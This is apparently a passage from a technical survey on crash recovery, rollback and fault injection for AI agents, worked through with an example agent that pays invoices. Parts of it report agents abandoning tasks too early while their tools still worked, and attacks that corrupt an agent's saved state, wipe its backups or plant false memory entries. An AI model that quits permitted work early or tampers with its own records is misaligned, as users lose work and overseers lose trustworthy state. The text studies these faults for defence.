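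In a recovery test on customer-service tasks, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without duplicates or leftover effects, compared with 53% for restoring a checkpoint and 0 to 7% for the other six methods. Even without faults, Atomix completed only 60% of a smaller sample of tasks. Each method was tested on 30 tasks, so the difference between Atomix and checkpoint restore could easily be chance. The email test is stronger evidence for Atomix because checkpoint restore repeated messages in that test.

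Atomix adds only microseconds to each tool call, and the developer writes about 17 lines of code per tool. The harness must also track unfinished work correctly. If it raises a frontier too early, it can allow conflicting actions. If an agent hangs, other tasks that need the same resource have to wait.

Atomix can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If a task ends with two payments, it releases them one at a time. If the first goes through and the second keeps failing, it records the partial result and alerts the operator. The prototype runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it performs each action exactly once after a crash.

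### Agentic Transaction: committing one validated step at a time

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a commit rule to smaller pieces of work. Its data-analysis agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. Only work that passes the check enters the agent's memory and workspace. If the check fails, the agent discards the attempt and tries again.

An error or a language model's criticism can trigger a retry. So can a test of whether the code relies on what the agent found in the data. A small model measures its confidence in a piece of code with n tokens as

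confidence = exp((1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the small model gives to token i. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The system calculates the confidence with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the two values are close, the evidence probably had little influence on the code, so the agent tries again.

On 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model, Qwen3.5. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the agent scored 77.4% and Claude Code 74.2%. The agent took more than twice as many coding steps as Claude Code with both models. The average cost per task rose from $0.08 to $0.10 with Qwen3.5, and from $0.12 to $0.61 with GLM-5.2.

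When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts enter the memory and workspace on one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Leftovers from failed work seem to mislead later steps. They intend their commit rule to cover external actions too, but these tasks involved only data files, so the experiment doesn't test whether the system can safely hold back a payment.

### When the model needs the result of a held action

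An agent often needs the result of one action to choose the next. Cordon handles this for files by letting the agent read its own uncommitted changes. But a harness can't produce a genuine receipt for a payment that the payment service hasn't received.

Atomix gives the model a placeholder indicating that the action is queued. This is enough if the model only needs confirmation that the harness accepted the request. But if the next step is to send the supplier the payment's reference number, the agent can't continue, because that number doesn't exist yet.

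The developer can end the transaction at the payment and start a new one after the receipt arrives. The agent then has the real reference number, but a later failure can no longer cancel the payment. Holding actions back therefore works best for actions near the end of a task, when no later step depends on their results.

Some services avoid this choice by splitting an action into a reservation and a confirmation, an approach called Try-Confirm-Cancel. For a payment, the service sets the money aside and returns a real reference number, and the harness later confirms or cancels the payment. One of the methods that sent no wrong emails in the Atomix test uses this approach. Try-Confirm-Cancel requires a service that supports reservations, or extra code for each tool.

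Compaction could also turn the placeholder "payment queued" into "payment sent". If the transaction later fails, the harness should tell the model explicitly that the payment never went out. Otherwise the placeholder stays in the context, and the agent may continue as if the payment were still queued.

### Planarian: restoring files and reversing remote changes together

Holding and compensating deal with external actions, but a rollback usually has to restore local files too. In Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, one command does both. Planarian saves the sandbox's files and running programs, along with the agent's position in its sequence of requests to outside services. To roll back, it goes through these steps:

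1. It stops the sandbox.
2. It reverses the later outside requests, from last to first.
3. It restores the files and then the running programs.
4. It gives the harness a description of the restored state and of what happened in earlier attempts, which the harness adds to the agent's context.

Planarian leaves the old conversation in place, so the agent can learn from the failed attempt. The notice in step 4 is meant to keep the agent from relying on logged changes that the rollback has undone.

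The prototype can reverse only database requests. Before changing a row, it saves the old values in the same database transaction, so a rollback can put them back. It rejects any request that it can't reverse. This is a safe default, but it would stop the invoice agent from sending an email or making a nonrefundable payment.

Guo and colleagues measured how much time Planarian added to three sets of recorded tasks.

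| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software-building tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, including remote changes | 3% | Not tested |

In the database tasks, Planarian took a snapshot after every request and later rolled back both the sandbox and the database. The overhead was low because most snapshots ran while the agent was waiting for the model. The Planarian paper reports how long these rollbacks took, but not how often an agent then finished its task correctly.

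In tests on games, an agent that could roll back to earlier states scored 15 times as high in a Mario game as one that couldn't, and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Taking snapshots without allowing rollbacks also raised the scores somewhat, perhaps because it changed the games' timing. Games are a favourable case for rollback because returning to an earlier state undoes everything, and no outsider has acted on what was undone.

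Changes to a shared database are harder to undo. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. Suppose the agent changes Harlow's payment terms from 30 days to 60, and a colleague then corrects them to 45. A rollback that just restored the saved value would erase the correction. The harness should check that the row still contains the agent's value before it reverses the change, and ask a person if it doesn't.

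### DART: when later work forbids a rollback

DART, the recovery system that Yang and colleagues built, addresses a similar problem within a single task. Before rolling back one failed part, it checks whether the work can safely resume from an earlier point. For a possible restart point b in a piece of work I, the rule is

Recoverable(b, I) ⇔ Decidable ∧ Closed ∧ Separable ∧ Controllable

| Condition | What must be true | How it could fail for the invoice agent |
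| --- | --- | --- |
| Decidable | The system can identify exactly which piece of work failed | The log contains two attempts at invoice 17 and doesn't show which one failed |
| Closed | The work had reached a complete handover at that point | The agent had read the amount but hadn't yet chosen a bank account |
| Separable | Restarting there repeats only the failed work | The restart would also reopen invoice 16 |
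| Controllable | The rules allow the system to undo the effects since that point | A payment has gone out since then |

These conditions determine which restart points are suitable, but they don't cover work that finished later. DART also checks whether any finished work has used the output it is about to undo. If so, DART blocks the rollback, which prevents the mismatched calendar invitations described earlier.

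If several restart points pass, DART uses the latest. If none passes, it reruns the whole task. An agent that makes payments should ask a person before rerunning, or compensate for payments already made.

DART allowed 35 of 47 recovery attempts and blocked the other 12. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 47 decisions and judged them correct. With only 35 allowed rollbacks, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 8%. When the team turned off the check for later work, DART allowed rollbacks that invalidated a finished schedule and a finished repair.

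DART requires people to define the restart points, the links between tasks and the permitted effects in advance. It also responds only to failures that produce a visible signal, such as an error or a timeout, so it would not react if the agent paid the wrong supplier and every tool reported success.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The right protection depends on how completely the harness can undo an action.

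| Class | What undoing it achieves | Invoice agent | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | The earlier state returns exactly | A ledger edit that nobody else has seen | Work on a separate copy, or restore a snapshot |
| Compensable | A new action offsets the result, perhaps at a cost | An order that the supplier will cancel for a fee | Save the reversal and its inputs in advance |
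| Irreversible | Nothing can reliably take it back | An email, or a transfer to a fraudster | Hold the action until every check has passed |

An action's class can change over time. A ledger edit stops being fully reversible once an accountant has used the total. An order may be free to cancel until the supplier ships it. A payment is compensable only if the recipient can and will return the money, so the harness should treat a payment to a new supplier as irreversible.

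The harness should also treat tools without a label as irreversible. This will delay some harmless actions, but a person can label those tools later. If the harness treats an unlabelled tool as harmless, people may not notice the mistake until the tool has made a payment that nobody can recover.

Safeguards for irreversible actions have to work before or during release. The harness can hold an action until the rest of the task has succeeded, check a payment's recipient and amount again, and ask for approval. It should then release actions one at a time, each with an idempotency key. A daily spending limit caps the loss if all these checks miss the same mistake. These measures can't correct a payment that was already wrong when it was approved.

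The order of steps also matters. When buying the desk, the agent paid before it knew whether a van was available. If it had tried to book the van before paying, it would only have had to cancel the order when the booking failed, and would not have needed a refund.

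## Checks before a restarted agent acts, and tests that crash it on purpose

After a crash, a harness can often reload the latest saved state within seconds, but it still has to determine when the agent may use its tools again. If the invoice agent starts paying invoices before the harness has checked the agent's records, the agent may repeat a payment or follow a rule file that is missing its last lines.

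### A restart procedure

The procedure below combines safeguards from the works discussed so far and a few new ones. Nobody has tested the eight steps together.

| Step | What the harness does | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Allow reading only | Blocks every tool that can change something | Code |
| 2. Verify files and versions | Recomputes checksums and compares version numbers with a list kept elsewhere | Code |
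| 3. Finish or undo logged changes | Has the database complete committed changes and reverse unfinished ones | Code |
| 4. Compare records | Checks the task list against the workspace and outside services | Code for amounts and identifiers, a model for free text |
| 5. Reload standing rules | Takes them from a copy that the agent can't change | Code, or a person if the copy may be out of date |
| 6. Recheck approvals and credentials | Asks the issuing system whether each one is still valid and unused | Code, or a person if an approval has lapsed |
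| 7. Settle unknown outcomes | Looks up each unfinished request or resends it with its original key | Code if the service supports this, otherwise a person |
| 8. Re-enable irreversible tools | Turns them on one at a time as their checks pass | Code, or a person if a check failed |

The first step has to take effect before the harness accepts any request. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a server that replays its log before it accepts connections, so no request can run against half-restored state. The old process may still be running, for example if a network fault made it look dead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a safeguard used in older distributed systems, in which each new process gets a higher number and tools reject requests that carry a lower one.

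Step 3 covers only changes inside the database. Payments wait until step 7 because resending one requires current rules and a valid approval. In step 4, a model can suggest which invoice an unnumbered note refers to, but that suggestion alone shouldn't unlock a tool.

Some harnesses already do parts of this. The one in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) skips a half-written last line in its log and labels an interrupted call "outcome unknown", even if the call never started.

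Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested whether step 7 is needed. Xu injected crashes into a small agent system that updated simulated alerts, tickets and cases, while a separate record at the receiving end counted the actions carried out. In 200 crash and replay cases, the full system never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. When Xu switched off only the part that checked the receiving end after a crash, the system still made no duplicates, but all 100 crashes that came just after an action left its outcome unresolved. An idempotency key makes it safe to contact the service again, but the harness still has to do so to find out what happened. The trials reused 24 constructed cases, and Xu built all the versions, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

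### Restarting the invoice agent after a lost receipt

Suppose the invoice agent sends $740 for invoice 17, and its process dies before the harness saves the receipt. The harness was also rewriting the memory file in place, so only the first line, "Pay invoices on Fridays", is left. The $500 rule and "Don't touch the reserve account" are gone.

1. The harness starts process 8 and blocks its payment and email tools. The payment tool will now reject requests from process 7.
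2. The memory file fails its checksum, so the harness renames it and keeps it as evidence. The task list and ledger pass.
3. The database log contains a committed change that marks invoice 16 as paid, and the database applies it. For invoice 17, the log has only the saved payment request, with its approval and key K17, marked "pending".
4. Using a read-only login, the harness asks the payment service for this week's payments. The list includes invoice 16 but not invoice 17. The payment may not be visible yet, so the harness records invoice 17 as unknown rather than unpaid.
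5. The harness loads version 12 of the rules from the protected copy. The separate version list also ends at 12, so no later rule is missing. If the list ended at 13, the manager would have to supply the missing change.
6. The approval is still valid for invoice 17, $740 and key K17. The agent's login to the payment service has expired, so the harness renews it and selects account Main again, as the saved request specifies.
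7. The harness resends the saved request with K17, without calling the model. The service returns the receipt for the first payment. In one transaction, the harness saves the receipt, marks the invoice as paid and marks the approval as spent.
8. The harness confirms that every paid invoice has one receipt and that every payment above $500 has one approval. It re-enables the payment tool and tells the model that the agent restarted and that invoice 17 is paid.

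If the payment service didn't accept keys, step 7 would end with a question to the manager. The harness could let the agent pay other invoices in the meantime, as long as it kept invoice 17 blocked.

### Stopping or continuing when a check fails

An agent that stops whenever something is uncertain is less available. Xu's full system marked an action as complete only if it had saved evidence of it. When Xu blocked evidence from being saved, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Even without faults, the full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. Xu concludes that developers should choose explicitly whether the system stops or proceeds.

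A rough comparison can guide that choice. Let q be the probability that continuing causes harm, H the cost of that harm, and c the hourly cost of stopping for t hours. Stopping is cheaper when

qH > ct

If a damaged ledger creates a 2% chance of $5,000 in wrong payments, continuing has an expected cost of $100. If a person can check the ledger in two hours and each hour of delay costs $20, stopping costs $40. The result differs by tool because H does:

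| Tool | If a check fails | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read invoices | Continue | Reading changes nothing |
| Edit the ledger | Continue on a separate copy | The harness can discard the copy |
| Message the manager | Continue | The agent needs a way to ask for help |
| Pay a supplier | Stop | The money may not come back |
| Cancel a scheduled payment | Ask a person, with a deadline | Waiting too long lets a wrong payment go out |

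A stopped agent also has to alert someone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a system that used one record for both a read and an irreversible change. When the read failed temporarily, the system closed the record and stopped reporting work it still had not done. A monitoring program relied on the same record, so it went silent too.

Models sometimes misjudge when to stop. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents tasks on a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing code, and injected tool failures. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral reminder to take another turn or advice that listed the unfinished steps and told it to report the task as incomplete if any step stayed blocked. With GPT-4o mini, the advice lowered the success rate from 65.7% to 57.4%. In all 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, the obstacle was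 a rate limit lasting one or five seconds, and the agents given the advice gave up while they still had their tools.

Gupta couldn't isolate which part of the advice caused this, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini showed no clear difference. But in a separate experiment with bursts of server errors, the advice also lowered the success rate of the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol by 7.9 points. Code can recognise a temporary error and wait, so the harness should handle such errors before prompting the model to decide whether to stop.

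### How Inspect resumes an interrupted evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software runs tests of AI agents, which can last for days. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect can save the agent's registered state, such as its messages, along with chosen sandbox folders and the test's event history. By default, it saves a checkpoint about every 500,000 tokens. It waits for the end of a turn, so it never saves during a tool call, but a ten-minute call can delay the next checkpoint.

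Inspect writes a small record file as the last step of each checkpoint, and treats the checkpoint as complete only if that file exists. If a crash interrupts the save, Inspect discards the partial checkpoint at the next start.

To resume, Inspect creates a fresh sandbox, runs its setup script and restores the chosen folders. It checks the saved files before writing any of them. The run stops with an error that identifies the problem if the save includes files from outside those folders or certain special files, such as programs that run with their owner's privileges. The same happens if the developer has changed the list of folders since the save. Inspect also restores the main counts of tokens and time used, so a crash doesn't give the agent a fresh budget.

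However, if a save fails, Inspect continues by default, as CrewAI does, though developers can make it stop. Handling failed saves and failed restores differently suits evaluations, because a missing checkpoint may waste computing time, but a faulty restore could produce a false test result. Inspect doesn't save running programs or undo external effects, so its checkpoints alone wouldn't resolve the payment problem with invoice 17.

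### Restoring an old backup

After a crash, the harness loads the newest valid state. People usually restore an older backup because they have found damage that is days old, and the restore also reverses every correct change made since the backup. Suppose the company restores Monday's memory on Thursday:

| Change since Monday | After the restore |
| --- | --- |
| The company deleted a former supplier's bank details | The details are back |
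| The manager withdrew permission to use the reserve account | The permission looks valid |
| Someone corrected the approval limit from $800 to $500 | The limit is $800 again |

Deleted information can return even without a restore. In a test described in *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), researchers deleted a travel itinerary from an agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone. An entry reappeared after 11 idle minutes because the conversation and other source material were still available. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that a rollback cover summaries, search indexes, permissions, cached plans and external outputs, as well as the original memory.

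Revoked rules can persist in a similar way. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that the memory system Graphiti marks a revoked rule with dates but still returns it by default. Restoring a backup from before the revocation would remove even those dates.

The restored memory may also conflict with parts of the agent that nobody restored. tianpan.co's *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn* gives the example of a team that restores only an agent's memory after an attacker has planted false entries. The old memory refers to a tool that has since been renamed, while the separate search index still contains the false entries. The newer system prompt includes corrections for behaviour that the agent no longer has. The article recommends using a consistency group, a standard data storage method in which the system briefly pauses writes and copies all related parts at the same moment.

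Backups also need protection from the agent itself. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested eight attacks that damaged an agent's saved state and destroyed the backups within the agent's reach. Backups outside its reach restored the exact files after all eight attacks, but each restore lost the one legitimate update that the researchers had added after the backup.

To limit such losses, the company can keep a list of deletions, withdrawn permissions and corrections in a place the restore won't change. After loading the backup, the harness reapplies the changes on the list and then follows the eight steps. A person should review the list before the harness reapplies it, because one of the changes made after the backup may be the damage the restore was meant to remove.

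### Crashing the agent on purpose

A crash test starts with a list of every durable write and external call in a job. For one approved payment, the invoice agent might make nine writes, such as saving the request and the receipt, and three external calls: a question to the manager, the payment and an email to the supplier. For each of these 12 points, the tester does the following:

1. Kill the process just before the point.
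2. Restart the agent and let it finish.
3. Check the invariants.
4. Reset everything and repeat, killing the process just after the point.

Two kills at each of 12 points give 24 runs per scenario. For the invoice agent, the invariants could be:

- The payment service made no more than one payment for the invoice.
- Every payment above $500 used one approval, and no approval paid for anything else.
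- The agent's rules match the protected copy.
- The run eventually pays the invoice or asks a person for help.

Without the last invariant, an agent that does nothing would pass. The tester should count payments in the simulated payment service, because the agent's own log may be missing a payment.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends five kill points for each external effect. Two of them fall inside the call, one after the request leaves but before the service acts, and the other after the service acts but before its reply arrives. Adding these for all three external calls would bring the total to 30 runs.

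The book also advises writing down the expected result before the test and triggering the kill at a named point instead of after a set number of seconds. The test software must confirm that the kill happened at that point, and it must not give the restarted agent information it would not have in real use.

A deliberately naive version of the agent should fail the same test. If it passes, the test isn't working. In the book's example, a naive program crashed after sending a code host a request to merge a change. After the restart, it sent the request again and reported success. The protected version sent the request once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. Recovery code needs its own crash tests because it can resend payments or delete records.

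*Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) applies this method to an index of a code repository. The test pauses the program at one of five points during an update, kills it, restarts it and compares its answer with that of an index built from scratch. The test runs 30 times at each point on each of two repositories, for a total of 300 trials.

### What a passed crash test can miss

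Text in the page cache survives a killed process but not a power cut, so the agent could pass all 24 runs and still lose its memory file when the power fails. The test also can't reveal a fault at a write the tester left off the list, or one that arises because a real payment service treats keys differently from the simulated one.

A few successful runs are weak evidence when the outcome varies. If recovery at one point fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is

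(1 − p)ⁿ

If each run fails with probability p = 0.26, ten runs will all pass about 5% of the time. Ten passes can't rule out a failure rate of around a quarter, while 300 passes would make a rate above 1% unlikely. Testers can remove variation in the model's output by replaying recorded responses, as Xu did, but they also need live runs to see what the model does with the restored context.

The invariants may also omit the fault that matters. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) tested a system that logs and checks agents' decisions, killing it 144 times within one process and 81 times through its server. While designing another experiment, Arslan found that the system could apply a person's approval to a different proposal, raising the approved amount from 100 to 1,000,000. The system had passed its own audit because the audit checked each decision separately.

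Results can also change with the software version, the length of the history and the number of earlier crashes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a recovery that passed all 13 checks, but treats this as evidence about only one kill point in one configuration. Even a much larger test wouldn't show how often crashes happen in ordinary use.

### Benchmarks that inject faults

Most fault-injection benchmarks for agents disrupt prompts, messages or tool calls but leave the agent's process running. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), for example, tests agents by giving them faulty tools. It adapts this method from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause failures in working systems.

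Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three systems in which several agents work together. They simulated memory loss by deleting parts of the conversation history. For each fault f, they calculated a robustness score:

RS = tasks solved with fault f / tasks solved without faults

When important information was missing, Camel, where two agents pass messages back and forth, scored about 67%. MetaGPT, where agents can look up earlier messages in a shared store, scored above 90%. The difference supports keeping rules and task records somewhere the agent can reread them.

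A more capable model didn't always help. In a third system, Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues told the checking agent to trust another agent's output unconditionally, then inserted errors into that output. The robustness score was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more closely. A corrupted rule in memory could have a similar effect, so a harness shouldn't rely on a strong model to detect it.

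Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, disrupted calls to external tools in a 1,350-run experiment. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. An open model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion.

Gupta's benchmark comes closer to simulating a restart because its faults include losing a response after a change has gone through and revoking a permission partway through a task. It also checks whether the agent followed the required steps. Of 1,879 runs with known results, 318 left the correct files and issues but did not meet all the requirements, mostly because the agent had skipped required reading. A crash test that checks only the final files would count those runs as successes.

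These benchmarks can't replace a test that kills the agent during a memory write. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can disrupt messages, model calls and tool calls, but lists memory faults as future work.

### The AOEP-v0 pilot

In their survey, Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which tests stored state directly. Its pilot version, AOEP-v0, sends a memory system a series of events in nine fault patterns, including a repeated write after a restart, a deletion request, a withdrawn permission and an untrusted instruction from a tool. It then runs neutral queries about the stored state, and fixed code scores the answers.

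The first part of the score covers 15 actions the system must take, such as recording a deletion, reporting the current permission and logging a rollback. The second part has 41 checks for things that shouldn't happen, such as a deleted value reappearing.

| System | Duties met | Other checks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference program that applies the rules directly | 15/15 | 41/41 |
| No memory | 0/15 | 41/41 |
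| Three systems that store the full text of events | 7/15 each | 40/41 each |
| Imitation of Mem0 | 4/15 | 38/41 |
| Mem0, run locally | 3/15 | 36/41 |

Ding and colleagues report the duties separately because a system with no memory can't leak anything. The three full-text systems retrieved information in different ways but met the same number of duties. They could recall that someone had deleted a value, but they had no dedicated place to store the current permission version, an unresolved conflict or a rollback. The two Mem0 configurations did worse because they reduced each event to short facts and lost some of its structure.

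The main runs used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to read the stored text. Three other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did no better on the duties, but Ding and colleagues didn't test a frontier model. The reference program's perfect score shows only that a system can meet all the duties. The pilot also didn't test whether adding fields for permissions, deletions and sources to Mem0 would close the gap, so its results don't show whether the gap comes from Mem0's approach or the missing fields. AOEP-v0 checks whether a system logs a rollback, but not how long recovery takes or whether the recovered agent repeats a payment.
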